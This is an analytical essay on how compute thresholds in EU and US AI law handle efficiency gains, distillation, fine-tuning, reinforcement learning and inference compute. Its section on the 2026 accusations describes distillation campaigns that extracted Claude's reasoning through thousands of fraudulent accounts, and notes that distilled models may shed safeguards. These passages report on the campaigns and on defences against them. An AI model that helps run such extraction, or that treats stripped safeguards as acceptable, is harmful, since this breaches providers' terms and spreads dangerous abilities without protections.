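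Which way a line should move depends on its purpose. If it follows the largest runs, it has to rise about as fast as they do. If it follows a fixed capability, it has to fall as efficiency improves. Starting both at 10^25 and assuming that the largest runs grow 4.5-fold a year, they separate quickly:

| Years later | Line that follows a capability, 3 times a year | Line that follows a capability, 6 times a year | Line that follows the largest runs |
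|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 1.7 × 10^24 | 4.5 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^23 | 2.0 × 10^26 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^23 | 4.6 × 10^22 | 9.1 × 10^26 |

After three years, the two kinds of threshold differ by a factor of about 2,500 at the slower rate of efficiency gain and 20,000 at the faster one. No threshold set between them would serve both purposes.

Erben and colleagues list two other reasons to raise a threshold. Society may adapt to a capability, for example by using AI to fix the software flaws that AI can find, so that a once-dangerous model no longer is. Regulators also have limited staff to assess models. Algorithmic efficiency is the only factor on their list that favors lowering the threshold, and any reduction would bring in many more models. They ask the Commission to decide whether it wants early notice of what is coming at the frontier or coverage of every model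 at a given level of capability, and they base their own advice on the first.

That advice was to raise the EU threshold to 10^26 and have the enforcement authority review it twice a year with technical experts. Each review would look at how many models the threshold covers, how much recent models have improved, and the evidence on efficiency. Raising the threshold once would not be enough for long. If the largest training runs grow 4.5-fold a year, they grow tenfold in about 18 months, so a threshold that suited the frontier in mid-2025 would need another tenfold rise around the end of 2026.

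If a threshold is tied automatically to the largest training run, developers have to know the size of that run to know their own duties, but rivals keep the figure secret or leave outsiders to estimate it. A single new run can also change which models are covered. For example, if the largest known run is 10^27 and the threshold is a tenth of that, a model trained with 2 × 10^26 is covered. If a competitor then announces a run of 3 × 10^27, the threshold rises to 3 × 10^26, and the developer of the first model no longer has safety duties for it, even though the model hasn't changed. Erben and colleagues suggest tying the threshold to the overall growth trend of frontier models instead, so that one unusual run wouldn't move it.

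California's vetoed Senate Bill 1047 tried to hold capability constant instead. According to the forum post *thoughts on sb 1047*, the bill also covered a model trained with less than 10^26 FLOP if its developer could expect it to match what a model above 10^26 could do in 2024. This accounts for efficiency gains in principle, but the developer has to work out the equivalent amount of compute. After two years, matching the 2024 performance of a 10^26 FLOP model would take about 10^25 FLOP if efficiency grew 3 times a year, 3 × 10^24 at 6 times, and 4 × 10^23 at 16 times. A developer that trained a model with 5 × 10^24 FLOP could have argued honestly that it was covered or that it was not.

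*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that triggers based on a model's characteristics, such as its training compute, may quickly go out of date, and that giving an agency the power to update them may not solve the problem. It proposes regulating large AI companies instead, as American law does in insurance and finance, where risky products also change fast. The legal research group LawAI agrees that quantitative thresholds will inevitably become obsolete, but for now it prefers compute, combined with other measures, to a threshold based on the developer. It recommends making the definition quick and easy to amend. Company thresholds also go out of date, because a fixed revenue figure covers more companies as the industry grows.

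### The EU's slow revision

Article 51(3) of the AI Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold by delegated act when necessary to reflect the state of the art, such as better algorithms or more efficient hardware. It sets no schedule, so the Commission decides when an update is necessary. A delegated act doesn't need a vote in favour, but the European Parliament and the Council of the EU have three months to object, and either can extend that by another three. A change could take up to six months to come into force after the Commission adopts it.

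By the summer of 2025, France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the Commission planned to brief member states on the update that September, and preferred to handle it separately from its wider effort to simplify digital law. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio was among the experts who supported a revision along with a rebuttal mechanism. The Act already lets a provider contest the presumption, so they probably wanted an easier way to do so.

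The French and German case for raising the threshold is about cost and does not depend on whether efficiency is improving. If the threshold moved to 10^26 FLOP, a European company that trains a model with 3 × 10^25 would no longer have any systemic-risk duties. But on the threefold estimate, that model would be better than any that existed when the Act's drafters chose 10^25. Raising the threshold is easier to defend if the Commission also looks for capable models below it, which it can designate individually.

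In February 2026, the Commission's priorities for the year included a review of the compute threshold, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), which relied on an internal note. The Commission also uses criteria for systemic risk to designate models below the threshold. The note listed work on those criteria among the items to set aside, though it was unclear whether that meant they would wait until 2027.

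By April it had still not committed to a new figure, and Bertuzzi described the issue as an early test of whether the Act can keep up with the market. A reasonable argument for waiting is that providers were preparing for enforcement in August, and raising the threshold a few months beforehand would have left some of them with safety programmes they no longer needed. The threshold was still 10^25 in autumn 2026.

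### California's review and the Anthropic draft

If California's first annual review, due by 1 January 2027, recommends a new definition, the legislature would still have to adopt it. So even a prompt change would probably take effect about a year after the evidence behind it. In that time, the largest training runs may grow four- or fivefold, and the compute needed for a given capability may fall to a third or a sixth of what it was.

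In June 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published a framework for US federal law (Anthropic, 2026). It would cover developers of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP if they also have more than $500 million a year in AI revenue or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Anthropic justifies the compute figure by the amount of compute currently needed to train potentially dangerous models. It adds that the figure may fall, that a capability threshold may make sense later, and that a government agency should review the criteria at least once a year.

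Politico reported on 16 October that Anthropic had turned the framework into a draft bill. A spokesperson told Reuters that the bill represents the framework's proposals, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The law firm Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) calls it an early, private draft and one of several competing proposals. The article attributes the revenue and spending test to the June framework, which leaves open whether the bill has kept it.

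David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, objected the next day in a post on X, which appears in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He asked whether 10^25 FLOP is still the frontier and predicted that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports that on 30 November he argued that the threshold is about 100 times below the roughly 10^27 FLOP used to train leading models, and that large laboratories could absorb the cost of compliance more easily than small ones.

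Sacks is probably right that the largest training runs have reached 10^27 FLOP, though no leading developer has published a figure that would confirm it. That would mean the largest runs have grown a little less than threefold a year since GPT-4, which is slower than the earlier trend. A start-up can also afford to cross 10^25 FLOP, which takes about 5.6 million H100-hours. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, that would cost around $11 million, not counting staff and experiments.

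His conclusion about start-ups depends on whether the bill keeps the framework's revenue and spending conditions. If it does, a start-up that rents $11 million of computing and sells very little is not covered, however good its model is. The exact compute figure would also matter less, because a company that spends $1 billion a year on AI research almost certainly trains models above both 10^25 and 10^26. The figure would matter mainly for companies that earn a lot from AI products and train medium-sized models of their own. If the bill has dropped the conditions, his objection is much stronger.

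The two sides also disagree about what the threshold is for. Sacks wants it to identify models near the frontier, while Anthropic's framework is meant to identify models that could be dangerous. A model far from the frontier could still be dangerous, because it can fall a hundredfold behind the leaders and remain more capable than the models that first worried lawmakers. Neither side has shown that models become dangerous at 10^25.

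Anthropic agreed to revise the draft, mostly because critics found it too weak. *Anthropic перепишет часть законопроекта об ИИ после критики со стороны специалистов* (2026), a Russian news report, lists "risk thresholds" among the things the company will reconsider. These are thresholds of harm, like those in the state laws' definition of catastrophic risk, and are unrelated to compute. This is clear from the reply by Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, which the blogger thezvi quotes at length in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. The reply does not mention the 10^25 line.

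How easily the threshold can be changed later may matter more than where it starts. According to thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, Charlie Bullock of LawAI describes the rulemaking powers in the draft as almost nonexistent and those in the FRONTIER Act, a rival bill that two House members introduced in the summer, as very strong. Without rulemaking, Congress would have to pass a new law each time the threshold went out of date, which is a poor fit for a number whose meaning may change by a factor of three or more every year. Bullock adds that there is a case for weaker rulemaking powers if one doesn't trust the executive branch to use them fairly.

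The lowest tier of duties in the FRONTIER Act has no revenue floor, according to the commentary *congress moves at tech pace the frontier act*, so transparency and incident-reporting duties start on the day a developer crosses the compute threshold. This tier would therefore cover a rich start-up that crosses the threshold but has no sales, which most of the state laws miss. Because compute alone decides coverage in this tier, Sacks's complaint about where a threshold is set would apply fully there.

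Anthropic's draft would override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. If Congress passed it with the reported figure, the main US threshold would drop from 10^26 to 10^25 while the EU considers raising its own. The two thresholds could again differ by a factor of ten, with the US threshold now the stricter one.

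## Does distillation hide the compute behind a model?

In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The teacher may have taken a hundred times as much compute to train, but the EU leaves that compute out of the student's total, and the American state laws don't mention it. The student's developer can therefore report a small figure that is correct but misleading, especially if the student gets much of its ability from the teacher.

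### Three ways to learn from a teacher

The oldest method copies the teacher's output probabilities, the chances that it gives to every possible next token. Ordinary training tells the student only which token did come next. In distillation, the teacher reads the same text, and the student learns to match the teacher's whole list of probabilities by minimising

L = −Σ q(x) ln p(x)

Here q(x) is the teacher's probability for token x, p(x) is the student's, and the sum covers the whole vocabulary. If, after "The capital of Australia is", the teacher gives Canberra 90% and Sydney 10%, while the student gives them 60% and 40%, L is 0.55. It falls to its minimum of 0.33 when the student matches the teacher. Ordinary training would push the student towards 100% for Canberra and would not teach it that Sydney is a far more plausible mistake than a random word.

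This method needs the teacher's full probabilities, which usually means having its weights. Commercial services typically return only text or the probabilities of a few likely tokens.

Training a student on a teacher's written answers requires much less access than training it on the teacher's full token probabilities. The developer sends the teacher many prompts, discards the poor answers, and fine-tunes the student on the rest as if people had written them. Any paying customer can do this. The student learns less from each token, however, because an answer shows only the token the teacher picked at each position.

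The third method uses reasoning traces, the step-by-step working that a reasoning model writes before its final answer. The developer trains the student on both the working and the answer, and can check the answers and discard traces that led to wrong ones. The method requires access to the teacher's full working, which companies that sell reasoning models often hide or summarise.

In all three cases the teacher only needs forward passes, at about two operations per parameter per token.

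### What students gain

DeepSeek released the best-known distilled models alongside R1 in January 2025. According to its paper on R1, the company fine-tuned six open models from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families on about 800,000 examples it had collected with R1. The table gives scores for R1 and four of the distilled models on a school mathematics competition (AIME 2024), graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) and programming problems (LiveCodeBench).

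| Model | Parameters | Mathematics | Science | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 671 billion, of which 37 billion are active for each token | 79.8% | 71.5% | 65.9% |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 62.1% | 57.2% |
| Qwen student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 59.1% | 53.1% |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 49.1% | 37.6% |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 33.8% | 16.9% |

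Tuning the student model took far less compute than pre-training it. If the examples averaged 5,000 tokens and DeepSeek used each one twice, tuning the 32-billion-parameter model took about 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP. Alibaba had pre-trained it on 18 trillion tokens, which comes to about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, more than 2,000 times as much.

DeepSeek also applied reinforcement learning directly to the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. After more than 10,000 training steps, the model scored 47.0% on the mathematics test, compared with 72.6% for the same model trained on R1's worked solutions.

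Later experiments used even less compute. In *s1* (2025), Muennighoff and colleagues fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,000 questions with reasoning traces from a Google model. The tuning took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, which is at most 2.5 × 10^19 FLOP. The model had solved 8 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems before and solved 17 after, though some of the gain came from making it reason for longer when it answered.

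Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) compares the compute used by reinforcement learning and distillation more directly. Reinforcement learning raised an 8-billion-parameter model's AIME 2024 score from 55.0% to 67.6% and took 17,920 chip-hours. Distillation raised the same starting model's score to 74.4% and took 1,800 chip-hours. In this form of distillation, the smaller model wrote the answers and a larger model supplied its own probabilities for each token.

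These results are stronger evidence about mathematics than about general ability. Erben and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which fine-tuning on high-quality synthetic data raised a 1.3-billion-parameter model's score on school arithmetic problems from 45% to 68%, using about 2% of the compute of its original training. Strong performance on that test had previously required models of about 34 billion parameters. But Erben and colleagues add that small models seem to lack the flexibility to reason across different subjects, and cite research that puts the current minimum for broader reasoning at around 1.6 billion parameters.

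Student models also do poorly on questions that require knowledge they did not acquire in pre-training. The smallest model distilled from R1 scored 33.8% on a four-option multiple-choice science test, where guessing would give 25%. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande and colleagues fine-tuned open models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters liked the results, but the models had mostly copied ChatGPT's style and barely improved on tasks that the training answers did not cover.

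A student model's own pre-training therefore still matters. In these experiments, a modest amount of distillation produced strong reasoning in models that had already taken 10^23 to 10^24 FLOP or more to train. That range is well below the EU's systemic-risk threshold.

### A student that reports 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

Suppose a company trains a teacher model with 3 × 10^26 FLOP. It pre-trains a smaller student with 3 × 10^24, generates answers with the teacher using 2 × 10^23, and tunes the student on them using another 10^23. The student's total of 3.3 × 10^24 is a third of the EU's systemic-risk threshold and a thirtieth of the American one. It excludes the teacher's training run, which was 91 times as large. The total would give the provider documentation duties under the EU's 10^23 criterion, but not safety duties.

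| Counting rule | Student's total | Teacher's training |
|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines, generated data kept private | 3.3 × 10^24 | Excluded |
| EU guidelines, generated data made public | 3.1 × 10^24 | Excluded |
| Erben and colleagues, written answers or traces | 3.1 × 10^24 | Excluded |
| Erben and colleagues, output probabilities | 3.3 × 10^24 | Excluded |
| State laws | 3.1 or 3.3 × 10^24 | Not mentioned |
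| Hypothetical rule that counts the teacher in full | 3.03 × 10^26 | Included |

The first five rules give almost the same result, and none of them would move the student across either threshold. The last rule would move it across both.

Under the European Commission's annex on training compute, providers need not count the compute used to train "parent" models for distillation, even when the parent is an earlier state of the same model. The annex gives no reason for this exclusion, which is hard to reconcile with the Commission's general rule that providers should count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities.

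The rule can also produce reported compute figures that differ about ninetyfold for two small models with similar abilities. Instead of training a new student, the company could delete most of the teacher's parameters and retrain the rest. It would then apparently have to count the full 3 × 10^26, because the smaller model would reuse the teacher's weights and the annex includes the compute behind reused weights.

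Erben and colleagues would also leave out the teacher's training. They wouldn't count generating the teacher's written answers, because those are reusable, but they would count computing its output probabilities, because they say the developer makes these for one particular student. This fits their test only in part, because the probabilities that a fixed teacher assigns to a fixed text don't depend on the student. They do in the Qwen3 method, where the teacher assesses text that the student has just written.

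Erben and colleagues would count the second model's training only when two models train each other, as when one produces fake images and the other learns to spot them. Each model then depends on the other's current state.

### State laws and New York's deleted clause

Besides the original training run, the states count only the compute used to modify "a preceding foundation model", in the words of the New York State Senate bill. A student model that the company pre-trained separately is not a modified version of the teacher, so the natural reading excludes the teacher's compute.

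New York's original act addressed distillation in a clause that the state later dropped. The National Law Review says the clause covered the use of a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller one with similar capabilities. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, in *Beyond FLOPs*, saw it as a sign that lawmakers were catching up with new training methods, and noted that a bill in Arizona had the same criterion. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) says the replacement definition comes almost word for word from California's law.

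The old clause would probably have missed the student in the example anyway. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, it applied only if the developer had spent at least $5 million on distillation. Assuming, as before, that an H100 costs $2 an hour and sustains 5 × 10^14 FLOP/s, generating the data and tuning the student would cost about $330,000. Adding the student's pre-training would bring the total to only $3.7 million. The phrase "similar capabilities" would also have been hard to apply, since R1's 32-billion-parameter student trailed its teacher by about seven points in mathematics and more than nine in science.

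When one company owns both models, the state laws cover that company because of the teacher, even if it never releases the teacher. The EU's duties depend on release, so a company that kept the teacher in-house and sold only the student in Europe could argue that it had placed no model above 10^25 FLOP on the market. The Commission might reply that the company was selling the teacher's abilities in another form, but its own rule for counting compute would not support that argument.

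### When the teacher belongs to someone else

When distillation crosses borders, a developer in one country buys answers from a teacher model run by a company in another. The developer knows how many tokens it bought, but not how many parameters the teacher has or how much compute went into training it. Erben and colleagues point out that a hardware-based estimate isn't possible for a closed model available only through an API, the interface a company uses to sell access to its model.

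A regulator may know little more than the developer about the teacher model's training compute. The Commission may have a confidential figure, but the American states don't collect one. Ansari adds that regulators have no independent way to check whether developers have used distillation to avoid a threshold.

Some student models have many teachers. Ultrafeedback, a public set of training examples, drew on 17 models, and Erben and colleagues note that many were closed models with undisclosed compute. They argue that even with complete records, nobody could reliably convert an improvement in the student into a share of a teacher's training compute. Adding up the training compute of all 17 models would reveal very little about the student.

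Distillation weakens comparisons between countries. If developers in one country distill heavily from models built in another, their reported compute will leave out much of the compute behind their models, and they will look more efficient than they are. A gap between two national totals could then come from better methods, distillation, or both.

One US federal rule already depends on such totals, although it regulates investors, not AI safety. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn report that the Treasury bans certain investments in Chinese companies whose AI systems took more than 10^25 FLOP to train, and requires notification of certain others above 10^23. A Chinese student model with a reported total of 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP would fall into the notification tier, even if its American teacher had taken thirty times the ban's threshold to train.

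### The accusations of 2026

American companies say that Chinese developers are distilling their models without permission and on a large scale. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of this in 2025, according to Semafor's *Anthropic accuses Chinese firms of distillation attacks* (2026). OpenAI also wrote to a committee of the US House of Representatives on 12 February 2026. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* quotes its claim that Chinese developers had moved from copying reasoning traces to longer processes that combine synthetic data, data cleaning and a form of reinforcement learning.

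Eleven days later, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of running more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic accuses DeepSeek, other Chinese AI developers of 'industrial-scale' copying*, Anthropic attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. DeepSeek's prompts allegedly asked Claude to write out its reasoning step by step, and to grade answers in a way that could support reinforcement learning.

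In September Anthropic widened the accusation to seven companies. ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026), an automated summary of a news report, attributes 151 million exchanges to an Alibaba operation alone. That figure needs confirmation from a better source.

The same month, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The advisory names six companies and describes distillation as the core of their development strategy. It also calls DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million misleading, because the figure omits the cost of data obtained by distillation.

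The advisory lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek used between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after R1 came out. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models. A company can see from its logs who sent unusual prompts, but not what the sender did with the answers. The American companies also compete with the developers they accuse, and Semafor notes that Anthropic has consistently supported export restrictions on China.

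DeepSeek had answered the earlier accusation in September 2025, when *Nature* published its paper on R1. It told the journal's referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. However, its base model had learned from the web, including any text by other models that people had posted there. If that is accurate, the EU's rules would let a provider leave out the compute behind that text, because the text was public. Computer Weekly reports a different response, that many people accuse the American companies of training on others' work without permission.

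The response so far has been mainly defensive. Anthropic describes the campaigns as violations of its terms of service and regional restrictions, and is strengthening its defences. The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend that companies share information about suspicious accounts and subtly alter the answers those accounts receive, which would make them less useful for training. An advisory imposes no penalty on the companies it names, and the November supply-chain accord is a promise to cooperate.

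Even if regulators accepted every accusation, the compute used to generate the answers would hardly change anyone's total. Suppose each of Anthropic's 16 million exchanges produced 2,000 tokens, and the teacher used 10^12 operations per token, as a model with 500 billion active parameters would. Generating them would take about 3.2 × 10^22 FLOP, or 0.3% of the EU threshold. The 151 million exchanges that ClawBeat reports would take about 3%, and answers ten times as long would raise that to 30%. Training the teacher took far more compute, but no law counts it toward the student's total.

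### Would counting the teacher make harmless models look large?

Counting the teacher's compute in full would produce some absurd results. A hospital might tune a one-billion-parameter model to summarise letters, using a few thousand answers from a teacher trained with 3 × 10^26 operations. The hospital's model would then be counted at three times the American threshold. If a hundred hospitals did this, the authorities would have a hundred new "frontier models" because of a single training run. Evidence from R1's smallest student suggests that such models would gain only a small part of the teacher's ability.

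The thresholds apply only to general models, which weakens the objection. A model that can only summarise letters would probably fall outside both the EU's and the states' definitions, whatever its compute, and the states' revenue test would exempt small developers from most duties. The problem would mostly affect small general chatbots.

But it is also unclear how far back the counting should go, since a teacher model may itself have learned from another model. R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP by the usual formula, if post-training was a fifth of the total. Adding that to the 32-billion-parameter Qwen student's pre-training gives about 7.6 × 10^24, below the EU threshold. DeepSeek's 70-billion-parameter Llama student would come to about 1.07 × 10^25, just above the threshold, although it scored slightly lower on the mathematics test (70.0%) than the Qwen student. If R1's base model also learned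 from GPT-4, as the US agencies allege, adding GPT-4's compute would put both students above the threshold.

Small models can also be harmful. Anthropic argues that models built by unauthorised distillation are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, so dangerous abilities could spread without them. Anthropic has a commercial reason to stress this, but the claim is plausible because a developer can leave refusals out of the training examples. A small model that is good at one dangerous task may be a greater concern than a larger model with good safeguards.

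New York's $5 million floor was an attempted compromise. It would have exempted the hospital, but also the student model in the worked example, and it would have covered fewer student models each year as computing became cheaper.

Leaving the teacher's compute out of the total is therefore the more defensible rule, as long as regulators don't treat a low total as evidence of low ability. The Commission could ask a provider which models' outputs it trained on and roughly how many tokens it used. Most developers can answer this from their records. The Commission could then test a student whose teacher was trained with far more than 10^25 FLOP, and designate the student as posing systemic risk if its results came close to the teacher's.

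## How do fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and inference change the picture?

A developer can also improve a model after pre-training without using a teacher model, by fine-tuning it on new examples, applying reinforcement learning, or letting it use more computation for each answer. Fine-tuning can take so little compute that it barely changes a model's total. Reinforcement learning can take a lot, and the laws mostly count it. None of the five laws with compute thresholds counts the computation a released model uses to answer questions, even when that computation makes the answers much better.

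### Half a day on one chip

In *TinyGSM* (Liu, Bubeck and colleagues, 2023), fine-tuning on synthetic data raised a 1.3-billion-parameter model's score on school mathematics from 45% to 68%, with about 2% of the compute originally used to train it. GPT-3.5 wrote 12.3 million problems in the style of GSM8K, a standard set of school mathematics questions, each with a short program that solved it. The 1.8 billion tokens cost about $3,600 to generate. Fine-tuning ran for up to 20,000 steps of 1,024 problems each, which is about 2.3 × 10^19 FLOP by the usual formula. A single H100 running at half its peak speed would finish that in 13 hours. A model with only 125 million parameters reached 63% after training on the same problems.

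The gain was narrow. GPT-3.5 generated the problems as variations on GSM8K's training questions, so the final test closely resembled what the model had trained on, and the result is weak evidence about its other abilities. But a developer with good examples of one dangerous skill might improve a model at that skill with just as little compute. The extra 2.3 × 10^19 operations are about one part in 400,000 of the EU's systemic-risk threshold, so the change would not be noticeable in any compute total.

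### The EU's one-third rule

When a provider fine-tunes its own model, the EU adds the compute used to that model's total. When another company fine-tunes it, the European Commission's indicative test is whether the modification took more than a third of the compute used to train the original model. If so, that company becomes a provider too. The Commission expects a change of that size to significantly alter the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. For a systemic-risk model, it also thinks the original provider could not reasonably have foreseen the change in risk.

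The test is relative because training a larger model on the same text takes more compute. Fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter model on a billion tokens takes ten times as many operations as fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model on the same tokens. A fixed limit would treat the two modifications differently even though the companies had done the same thing.

Often the modifier doesn't know how much compute the original model took. If it can't be expected to know the figure and can't estimate it, the Commission substitutes a third of a legal threshold, which is 10^25 FLOP if the original model poses systemic risk and 10^23 FLOP if it doesn't. The table applies both versions to an original model that took 3 × 10^25 FLOP.

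| Compute used to modify the model | Parent's total known: limit of 10^25 | Parent's total unknown: limit of 3.3 × 10^24 | Total under the US state laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10^24 | Not a provider | Not a provider | 3.2 × 10^25 |
| 8 × 10^24 | Not a provider | Provider, with systemic-risk duties | 3.8 × 10^25 |
| 1.2 × 10^25 | Provider, with systemic-risk duties | Provider, with systemic-risk duties | 4.2 × 10^25 |

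In the middle row, the modifier's duties depend on whether the developer of the parent model kept the parent's training compute secret. The difference is larger for ordinary models. If the parent took 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, the limit is 10^24 FLOP for a modifier that knows this and 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP for one that doesn't. An estimate of the parent's compute is enough, so a modifier has a good reason to make one.

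A company that becomes the provider of a modified ordinary model must document only its changes, and its copyright policy and training-data summary need to cover only the data it added. If the original is a systemic-risk model, the Commission presumes that the modified version has high-impact capabilities too, so the company must notify the Commission and take on all the safety duties. The Commission says that few modifications currently reach the limit and that it set the rule mainly with the future in mind. When a customer fine-tunes a model through an API, the Commission decides case by case who has modified it, and may consider who controls the weights.

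The rule can leave a model without a responsible provider. Suppose training a parent model took 9 × 10^24 FLOP and another company adds 2 × 10^24. The total of 1.1 × 10^25 is above the systemic-risk threshold, but the modification used only 22% of the parent's compute. On a literal reading, the modifier is not a provider, and the original provider did not do the extra training. Several companies in a row could also each add 30% without any of them becoming a provider. The test is only indicative, so the Commission could still argue that a modification changed the model significantly.

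The American states add the compute used in later modifications to that of the original run instead of comparing the two, and they set no minimum size for a modification. Every total in the table stays well below the 10^26 threshold, but a parent model at 9.5 × 10^25 would become a frontier model after a modification of just over 5 × 10^24, about 5% of its original compute. The EU would ignore a modification of that size if an outside company made it. Under state law, whether that company becomes a frontier developer depends on whether the state counts operations that somebody else performed.

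### How much compute reinforcement learning takes

*RL Excursions During Pre-Training* (2026) explains that in reinforcement learning the model learns from text it generates itself, so the developer has to keep generating new text as the model changes.

The best-known figure for post-training compute comes from Erben and colleagues, who put it at 20% of DeepSeek-R1's training total, citing an Epoch estimate. That share is probably too high. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* discusses a figure of about 3 × 10^24 FLOP for V3, R1's base model. If post-training made up 20% of the total, it took about 7.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

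*DeepSeek R1*, a secondary compilation of details about the model, lists 147,000 chip-hours on NVIDIA H800s for the later stages. Of these, 101,000 went to R1-Zero, an earlier model trained with reinforcement learning, 5,000 to creating data for fine-tuning, and 41,000 to R1 itself. At the H800's 8-bit peak of 1.5 × 10^15 FLOP/s, the chips could have performed at most 7.9 × 10^23 operations in those chip-hours. They would have had to sustain about 94% of their peak to reach the 20% share.

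Real chips fall well short of that in reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* assumes utilisation of 5% to 20% for reinforcement learning, against 15% to 35% for pre-training. At 5% to 20%, R1's later stages took between 4 × 10^22 and 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP, or roughly 1% to 5% of the total. The 20% estimate of their share may include work that the listed hours leave out, but it is much higher than this range. R1 is therefore better evidence that a little post-training can greatly improve a model than that reinforcement learning takes up much of the total compute.

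A company can also change a model substantially without becoming a provider under the one-third rule. Even if the 20% share is right, post-training took a quarter as much compute as V3's pre-training, so an outside company that turned V3 into R1 would have stayed below the limit.

In June 2025, SemiAnalysis' *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* reported that AI companies were generally spending little on reinforcement learning compared with pre-training. Developers have since put more compute into it, though outsiders can't tell how much more. SemiAnalysis' later *RL Environments and RL for Science* reports that OpenAI used one base model, GPT-4o, for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series. If so, 18 months of improvement in OpenAI's main models came from post-training alone. The philosopher Toby Ord also describes the shift toward reinforcement learning in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The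 Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*.

The most specific claim about a 2026 model comes from a marketing firm's blog post, Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026). It reports that Cursor, which makes a coding tool, used more compute for reinforcement learning on its Composer 1.5 model than was used to pre-train the base model. That would put post-training at more than half of the total. If the base came from another company, Cursor would also be well over the EU's one-third limit. The post extends the claim to frontier laboratories in general, but one coding model, whose base may have been fairly small, is not enough evidence for that. The leading American developers do not appear to have published the split between pre-training and post-training compute for their 2026 flagship models.

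### Rollouts and customer answers

Reinforcement learning is easier to include in a legal definition than to identify in a company's records, because chips do the same work during a rollout as when they answer a customer. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that a hardware-based estimate can't separate the operations used for one technique from those used for another. A developer that runs rollouts at night on the machines that serve customers by day would need to label every job in its records to count the two separately.

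Even with perfect labels, an outsider would have to allow for a wider range of plausible utilisation than in pre-training. At Epoch's figure of 5%, 30 million H100-hours of reinforcement learning come to 5.3 × 10^24 FLOP, about half the EU threshold, and at 20% they come to 2.1 × 10^25, about double it.

Some text is produced for users and later used for training, as when a chatbot answers a customer and the company then trains on the conversation. The EU counts the compute used to generate private synthetic data, but its guidelines don't address answers the company would have generated anyway. If a model with 100 billion active parameters writes a thousand tokens a day for each of 100 million users, a year of answers takes about 7 × 10^24 FLOP. Counting that compute could put a model trained on all of those answers over the 10^25 threshold.

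### More computation for each answer

A model can do better on a hard question by writing out more intermediate steps before answering, or by making many attempts from which the best is picked. Neither method changes its parameters. The second is older than today's reasoning models. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021), a model wrote many solutions to each GSM8K problem, and a second model, the verifier, scored them and chose one. The researchers trained the verifier only on whether each solution reached the right answer.

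Liu and colleagues added a verifier to their small models. The table gives their scores on GSM8K.

| Model | Attempts per question | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 125 million parameters, fine-tuned | 1 | 63.1% |
| 125 million parameters, fine-tuned, with a verifier of the same size | 48 | 68.9% |
| 1.3 billion parameters, fine-tuned | 1 | 68.2% |
| 1.3 billion parameters, fine-tuned, with a verifier of the same size | 48 | 81.5% |
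| GPT-3.5, which wrote the training problems | 1 | 77.4% |

With 48 attempts, the 125-million-parameter model slightly outscored a model ten times its size given one. With a verifier, the larger model outscored the model that had generated its training data. Training the verifier took some extra compute, but a law based on training compute would not count the compute used for the 48 attempts.

These results also show the method's limits. An early version of the 1.3-billion-parameter model failed on 6% of problems even when it had 32 attempts and any correct answer counted. If each attempt had an independent 68% chance of success, just five attempts would include a correct one 99.7% of the time, but some problems were beyond the model. It also scored 13 points lower with the verifier than when any correct attempt counted, because a verifier doesn't always recognise the right answer. More attempts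 therefore help most where checking is easy. This raises concern about cyberattacks, since an attacker can usually tell whether an attempt to break into a system has worked.

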